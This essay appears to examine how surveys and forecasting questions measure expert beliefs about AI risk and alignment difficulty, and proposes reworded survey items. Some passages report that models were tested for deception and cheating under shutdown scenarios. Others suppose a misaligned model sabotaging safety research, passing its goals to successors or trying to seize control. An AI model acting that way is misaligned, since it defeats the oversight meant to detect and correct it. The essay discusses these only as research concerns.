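In February 2026, people invited to the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, answered a survey about risk, AGI and how to spend the field's resources. Fifty-nine of them agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone.

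None of the questions was about how hard alignment is. The risk question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. If respondents mainly feared that AGI would arrive before alignment was solved, those who expected AGI sooner should have given higher risk estimates. Their estimates were only slightly higher. The correlation was −0.25, so differences in AGI dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 respondents that correlation is barely distinguishable from chance. Most of the disagreement about risk must have other sources, possibly including beliefs about alignment.

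The survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less into various areas. On a scale from −2 to +2, the average was +0.78 for preventing people from using AI to seize power, but −0.14 for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. The negative score could mean that these leaders had come to see alignment as easier, but it could equally mean that they thought it already gets most of the money, or that more money would not help. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

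The instruction was also ambiguous. One critic suspected that some respondents had imagined the whole field growing and asked for more of everything, while others had imagined a fixed budget in which every increase requires a cut elsewhere. The critic also complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, which the critic guessed covers about 30% of thinking on the subject. An organiser accepted that the event had a particular focus but thought the answers showed a wide range of views.

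Attendees also wrote memos for the meeting, which addressed alignment more directly than the survey did. Some attendees thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of earlier models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

### Whether failures can be corrected

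The same dispute had been public since late 2025. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, collects several of the more optimistic statements. Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress.

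Garriga-Alonso's main reason is that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He thinks no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next. He also argues that each aligned model can help align its successor, which will be only slightly more capable.

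Leike gives an example of this kind of learning at Anthropic. To test a model, researchers have a second AI try to provoke bad behaviour by placing the model in a scenario such as an imminent shutdown. A third AI judges the transcript. Some models released in early 2025 did badly on tests of deception and cheating. By November, Anthropic's newest model did much better than the ones the company had released in May, and fairly simple additions to the training data had reduced one kind of misbehaviour almost to zero. But *Alignment is not solved* warns that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Leike thinks that once people can't do this, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

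Hubinger, who works with Leike at Anthropic, agreed with Garriga-Alonso that a single new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world, but worried that it might not need to. Developers will probably use AI to design later AI, so a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and pass its own goals to its successor. Developers might then never notice the failure they were supposed to learn from, or might notice it but have no way to fix it.

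Hubinger also expects the gap between one model and the next to keep growing, which would make it harder for each model to oversee its successor. Another researcher objected that whether the gap grows depends on how it is measured. The length of task that AI can complete grows exponentially, but growth in scores from head-to-head comparisons of models is closer to linear. Neither directly measures how well one model can supervise the next.

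A reader of Leike's essay raised the further difficulty that thousands of copies of the same AI researcher may all make the same mistake, whereas human science corrects itself because different groups make different ones.

Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger could agree on how often alignment fails and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose developers build 20 generations of AI, and each has an independent 10% chance of being seriously misaligned. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the share of failures that developers notice and repair in time.

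| Failures repaired in time | Chance of at least one unrepaired failure | Failure rate per generation that would keep this chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 64% | 0.1% |
| None | 88% | 0.05% |

If developers can repair 99% of failures, a method can fail one time in 20 and still keep the total risk at 1%. If they can't repair any, it can fail only one time in 2,000, a rate 100 times lower. The real numbers are unknown, and failures would probably not be independent if each model helped to train the next. Still, much of the argument between the two researchers is about which row of the table applies.

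Required reliability also depends on how much total risk is acceptable. Transformer points out that a 5% chance of extinction, the low end of Dalrymple's range, could still make AI the biggest threat humanity faces. It also reports Russell's view that safe, aligned AI is possible, but that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

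Two similar estimates can also mean opposite things if they rest on different assumptions. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% if governments cooperated internationally and invested heavily in safety. That is within Dalrymple's range, but Dalrymple was assuming no further progress on alignment.

None of these polls included questions about how much risk respondents would accept or whether they expected developers to be able to correct failures. Someone who shares Dalrymple's estimate could therefore agree with AE Studio's statement if they would accept a 10% risk of extinction, but would strongly disagree if they applied Russell's standard.

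## Question designs that separate the meanings

Survey designers have for decades had ways to find out how people interpret a question, most of them inexpensive. Forecasters have developed two methods for getting useful answers to questions that nobody will ever be able to settle. Both sets of methods would help with questions about alignment, though people can still misreport the results of a well-designed question.

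### What respondents think a question means

In a cognitive interview, a researcher asks a few people to think aloud as they answer a draft questionnaire, and then to explain how they understood particular words. Such interviews had shown that people understood some terms in American health surveys differently, and in *How Unclear Terms Affect Survey Data*, Fowler (1992) measured how clarifying those terms changed the answers. For example, when asked how many days a week they had butter, some people counted margarine. When a revised question excluded margarine, a much larger share of respondents said they never had butter.

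Interviews with fifteen or twenty machine learning researchers would probably show whether they take "this problem" to mean specifying human values or controlling a powerful system, and what they think of as "other problems in AI". The interviews would not show how common each interpretation is. AI Impacts has tested new questions in interviews, but hasn't published any findings on how people interpret "hard".

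A split-ballot experiment measures how much wording matters by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of a question. In *Experiments in Wording Questions: II* (1941), Rugg compared two questions about public speeches against democracy. When asked whether the United States should "allow" them, 62% said no, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should "forbid" them, although the two answers amount to the same thing.

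AI Impacts could show half its respondents the original difficulty item and ask the other half how difficult the problem is "as a technical research problem". If the share answering "harder" or "much harder" changed from 57%, some people must have been reading the original differently. With 1,274 respondents split in two, the gap would have to exceed about 5.5 percentage points to rule out chance. A smaller gap would be hard to interpret, because the new wording could change how people read the question without changing their ratings, or could raise some ratings and lower others so that the changes cancel out.

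Better wording won't make everyone agree, either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed forecasts of when AGI will arrive and concluded that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. (Language models drafted most of this review, and RAND researchers checked it.)

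Anchoring vignettes help adjust for differences in how people use the same scale. Respondents answer the main question and also rate a few short descriptions that are identical for everyone. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) used them to compare how much say people in China and Mexico thought they had in government. Chinese respondents reported having more say than Mexican respondents did. But more than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an invented man who can't vote, believes that nobody in government cares about his problem and suffers in silence. When King and colleagues compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

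For alignment, the fixed cases could be a problem that ten good researchers would solve in a year and one that would take a thousand researchers a decade. The ratings would show how much work each person thinks a problem must take to count as "hard", which helps with vagueness but not with ambiguity. To separate the meanings, the cases would have to differ in kind. One could have a known solution that makes a product ten times as expensive to run, and another a cheap solution that nobody has found yet. Anyone who rates the first as a hard problem is counting competitive cost as difficulty, like one of the two engineers at the beginning. The method assumes that people understand the cases in the same way and apply the scale to them as they do to alignment.

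The most direct method is to ask people afterwards what they meant. In *Different Respondents Interpret Ordinary Questions Quite Differently*, Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad (2000) asked people whether they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives, then asked what they had counted. Just over half had counted cigarettes they took only a puff or two from, while about a quarter had counted only those they finished. People who differ this much about what counts as smoking a cigarette are unlikely to agree on what "hard" means.

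After the difficulty item, an alignment survey could list the seven meanings and "something else", and ask respondents which was closest to what they had in mind. This would measure *s*, the share with the research reading, which was unknown in the earlier calculation about the 57%. It would also let analysts separate out the people who took "hard" to mean that failure is likely. Some respondents will choose a meaning they had not thought of until they saw the list, so it would be sensible to ask a small random sample to explain their reading in their own words before they see the list.

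### Questions that nobody can cleanly settle

Even if everyone understands a question, there may be no event that answers it, as with failure by default.

One solution is a resolution council, a group of experts who agree in advance to rule on a question at a set date. They can judge what would have happened in an experiment nobody ran, whether results on two different tests are comparable, or whether a research programme looks promising. The Forecasting Research Institute uses small councils in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of several hundred experts that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems. "Substantially" is vague, so five specialists will vote on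 whether the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

A council could likewise rule on whether a method for aligning some specified kind of system exists, but forecasters would also have to allow for mistaken rulings. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a method will exist, and a 20% chance that the council will rule wrongly whether or not one does. The forecaster should give a 26% chance of a favourable ruling, with 18 points coming from mistaken rulings and only 8 from correct ones.

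The other solution requires no ruling. Karger and colleagues, who found good proxies for existential risk "elusive", propose also scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested a version in which forecasters form two separate teams and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. Forecasters who expect the other team to research a question carefully and try to get it right can best predict that median by giving their own best guess at the truth.

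The method did well in a randomised test on questions that had answers. People who predicted other forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people whose scores depended on the real outcome, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. The researchers then used it to ask superforecasters how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid-19, a question that could not be settled directly.

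The Covid forecasters were told to assume that each policy began immediately and that nothing else changed. More alignment surveys could do the same. Without that instruction, forecasters may predict more Covid deaths if the government requires masks than if it doesn't, even if they think masks work, because a government is more likely to require masks when the epidemic is bad. Similarly, a forecaster might expect more AI disasters in a world where governments triple alignment funding, because frightening events would be a likely reason for the increase. The 2020 LessWrong poll made a similar stipulation when it asked respondents to suppose that the alignment community stopped work on the day of the poll.

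Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters who agree for the wrong reasons. Three forecasters who all lazily answer "zero", for example, will match perfectly. The proposed remedy is to recruit people with strong records and tell everyone that at least one of them will do the work. That helps with laziness, but it doesn't help when the question is ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster thinks "hard" ought to mean failure by default but expects the other team to think of research difficulty. That forecaster will score best by answering about research difficulty. The forecasts would then converge on the most popular reading of the word, and the agreement could look like a consensus about AI, so an ambiguous question has to be fixed before anyone scores the answers.

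### How LEAP's 23% became a probability

LEAP's first survey included a question about the speed of AI progress, with detailed descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best human minds and do years of research in days, weeks or months. An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a human professional and costs no more. In December 2030, the institute will ask the panel which description fits best. If the panel no longer exists, the institute will recruit a new one with the same mix of expertise.

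The original report, released in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the rapid scenario being the closest match. But the institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, pointed out that the share of panelists expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability that the scenario will be the closest match. If a polling model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be much higher than 55%.

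The two can also differ widely here. Let *p* be an expert's probability that progress will be rapid, *a* the share of the panel that the expert expects to say "rapid" if it is, and *b* the share the expert expects to say so if it isn't. On average, the expert should expect a share of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* to say "rapid". The table gives combinations of *p*, *a* and *b* that produce an answer of 23%.

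| Share expected to say "rapid" if it is | Share expected to say "rapid" if it isn't | Probability of rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The two numbers match if the expert expects the whole panel to get it right, or if the mistakes they expect in each direction cancel out. The calculation assumes that experts gave the average share they expected. That is the best strategy if the institute uses squared-error scoring, as titotal says in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, but few people would work this out in the middle of a long questionnaire.

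Some respondents probably misunderstood the question. The report's text described the answers as probabilities of rapid progress, while a footnote described them as the probability that panellists would choose "rapid", which is a third meaning. titotal argues that if the authors mixed these up, respondents probably did too. One superforecaster on the panel admitted doing so. A cognitive interview might have caught this. The institute found a similar problem with a question on AI tutoring in schools, which Murphy and colleagues left out of their analysis because so many people had misinterpreted it.

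One of the report's co-authors at first defended calling the figures probabilities, arguing that the panel's vote would stand in for the truth. By early December the institute had corrected the wording, and the report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute reasonably argued that a prediction about a vote, unlike an opinion about the pace of progress, can be scored in 2030. Ezra Karger, another co-author, said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. But correcting the wording doesn't show what experts believe about rapid progress. titotal suggests asking experts about that directly, then asking separately how they expect the panel to vote.

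The institute's later AGI question has a clearer unit. In spring 2026 the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. The question is still easy to misdescribe, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives two different standards for AGI. The main text requires beating a professional at the 90th percentile on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a footnote on the same page requires beating "the top human performance", which is considerably harder.

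So precise wording prevents a result from being misread only if people repeat that wording when they report it. As a precaution, survey designers could write the headline sentence before sending out the survey and check that answers to the question would justify it.

### Rewriting the difficulty question

AI Impacts asked roughly how hard Russell's alignment problem is compared to other problems in AI. To replace that question with ones that each cover a single meaning, a designer first has to decide what counts as success. For example, they could define a *capable system* as an AI that can do any job done entirely on a computer as well as a good professional. The system *meets the standard* if, during a year of wide use, it knowingly acts against what its makers or users intend in no more than one task in a million.

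| Meaning | New item |
|---|---|
| Research difficulty | Suppose 10,000 qualified researchers work only on alignment from January 2027 to January 2032, using the AI tools of the time. What is the probability that they find a method for building capable systems that meet the standard? |
| Failure by default | Suppose a company releases a capable system in January 2032, and nobody has done any alignment work beyond what it takes to sell the product. What is the probability that the system fails the standard? |
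| Solved in time | Suppose the first capable system goes on sale in January 2032. Given the research you actually expect, what is the probability that someone has found such a method by then? |
| Competitive cost | Suppose such a method exists in January 2032. How many times as much computing would a system built with it need to do the same work? |
| Required reliability | Suppose a capable system in wide use in 2032 fails the standard. What is the probability that its developer corrects it before it does $1 billion of damage? |

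There is no separate item for the effort needed because the research item fixes effort at 50,000 researcher-years. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible in principle can answer 0% to that item.

Fixing the date keeps beliefs about AI timelines from affecting the answers. LEAP similarly fixed the speed of AI progress in a later survey about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance of such an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. If the institute hadn't specified the speed of progress, two experts who agreed on both figures but expected different speeds could have given answers several points apart.

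Now take two invented researchers, Quinn and Rosa, who both answered "harder" to the original question.

| New item | Quinn | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 researchers succeed by 2032 | 85% | 25% |
| A system fails the standard by default | 95% | 40% |
| Someone has a method by 2032 | 30% | 20% |
| Computing needed by an aligned system | 10 times as much | 1.05 times as much |
| Developer corrects a failure in time | 30% | 90% |

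Quinn thinks the research is manageable but that the world won't do enough of it, so Quinn's probability of success is 85% with the 10,000 researchers and 30% without them. Rosa thinks the research is so hard that extra people would barely help, but expects systems to behave fairly well anyway and developers to catch most failures.

Their answers also imply very different levels of danger. For Quinn, the chance that no method exists, the system fails and nobody corrects it in time is 70% × 95% × 70%, or about 47%. For Rosa it is 80% × 40% × 10%, or about 3%. These totals are rough. They are too high because they treat a world with an unfinished method as if it had no alignment research. They also leave out developers who have a method but won't pay for it, which matters more for Quinn. Still, Quinn finds the technical problem easier than Rosa does but gives answers that imply about fifteen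 times the risk, and the original question would not have distinguished them.

The new items would need testing too. "Knowingly" may puzzle people who doubt that an AI knows anything, and someone who expects capable systems by 2028 has to imagine a long delay. Researchers could use a split ballot, giving half the sample an earlier date, to see how much the date affects answers. If the items were used as forecasting questions, they would need different methods of resolution. Engineers could eventually measure the extra computing, and a council could rule on whether a method exists. Nobody will ever run the experiment with 10,000 researchers, so that item would have to rely on a council's judgment or on reciprocal scoring.

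### What the extra precision costs

The original item takes a few seconds to read, while the five new ones come with two definitions and ask for numbers that most people have never thought about. LEAP's experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey, but they joined a panel for that purpose. AI Impacts sent researchers unsolicited invitations, and about 15% responded. A much longer questionnaire could lower that share, and the people who finished it would probably be those most interested in alignment.

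Designers can limit the burden by giving each respondent only some of the items. If 1,274 people each answered two of the five items, chosen at random, every item would get about 510 answers. But only about 127 people would answer any particular pair, and nobody would answer all five, so researchers could no longer identify whole sets of beliefs like Quinn's or Rosa's.

A more serious problem is that a precise definition may miss what people care about. A popular system might perform a billion tasks a day, so it could defy its users a thousand times daily and still meet the standard. Few people would mind if those were white lies, but nobody would call the system aligned if one of them was an attempt to seize control of a power grid. A system could also behave perfectly for the one year that counts and then act against its developers the next year. Vasco Grilo wanted poll statements precise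 enough for Metaculus to publish, but that precision doesn't ensure that the statements address what people care about.

Detailed scenarios can also cause disagreement. Bouchard objected that LEAP's slowest scenario already included household robots that could load a dishwasher, so panellists who expected less progress had no suitable option and might have raised their estimates. One of the report's authors replied that other people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author added that including more scenarios makes a survey more complete but also more tiring, which makes the answers worse.

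Finally, when a question is reworded, the new answers can't be compared directly with those from earlier years. In spring 2026 the institute again asked LEAP's experts how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Because the same people answered the same question, a change in the sample can't explain the rise. If the institute had improved the wording in between, it could not have known whether the experts had changed their minds or were responding to the new wording.

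AI Impacts has a good reason to keep its difficulty item even though it is ambiguous, because no new question can show what researchers would have answered in 2016. The old item should come before any new ones, because a respondent who has just read five definitions will no longer understand "hard" as earlier respondents did. Asking the same people the old and new items would show which of the new answers best predict a rating of "harder".

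If a survey has room for only one more question, it should probably be the follow-up asking respondents which meaning they had in mind. It takes seconds to answer and leaves the original question unchanged. Repeating it over several surveys would also show whether researchers had started to interpret the original question differently, which nobody can now check for the rise from 33% to 57%.
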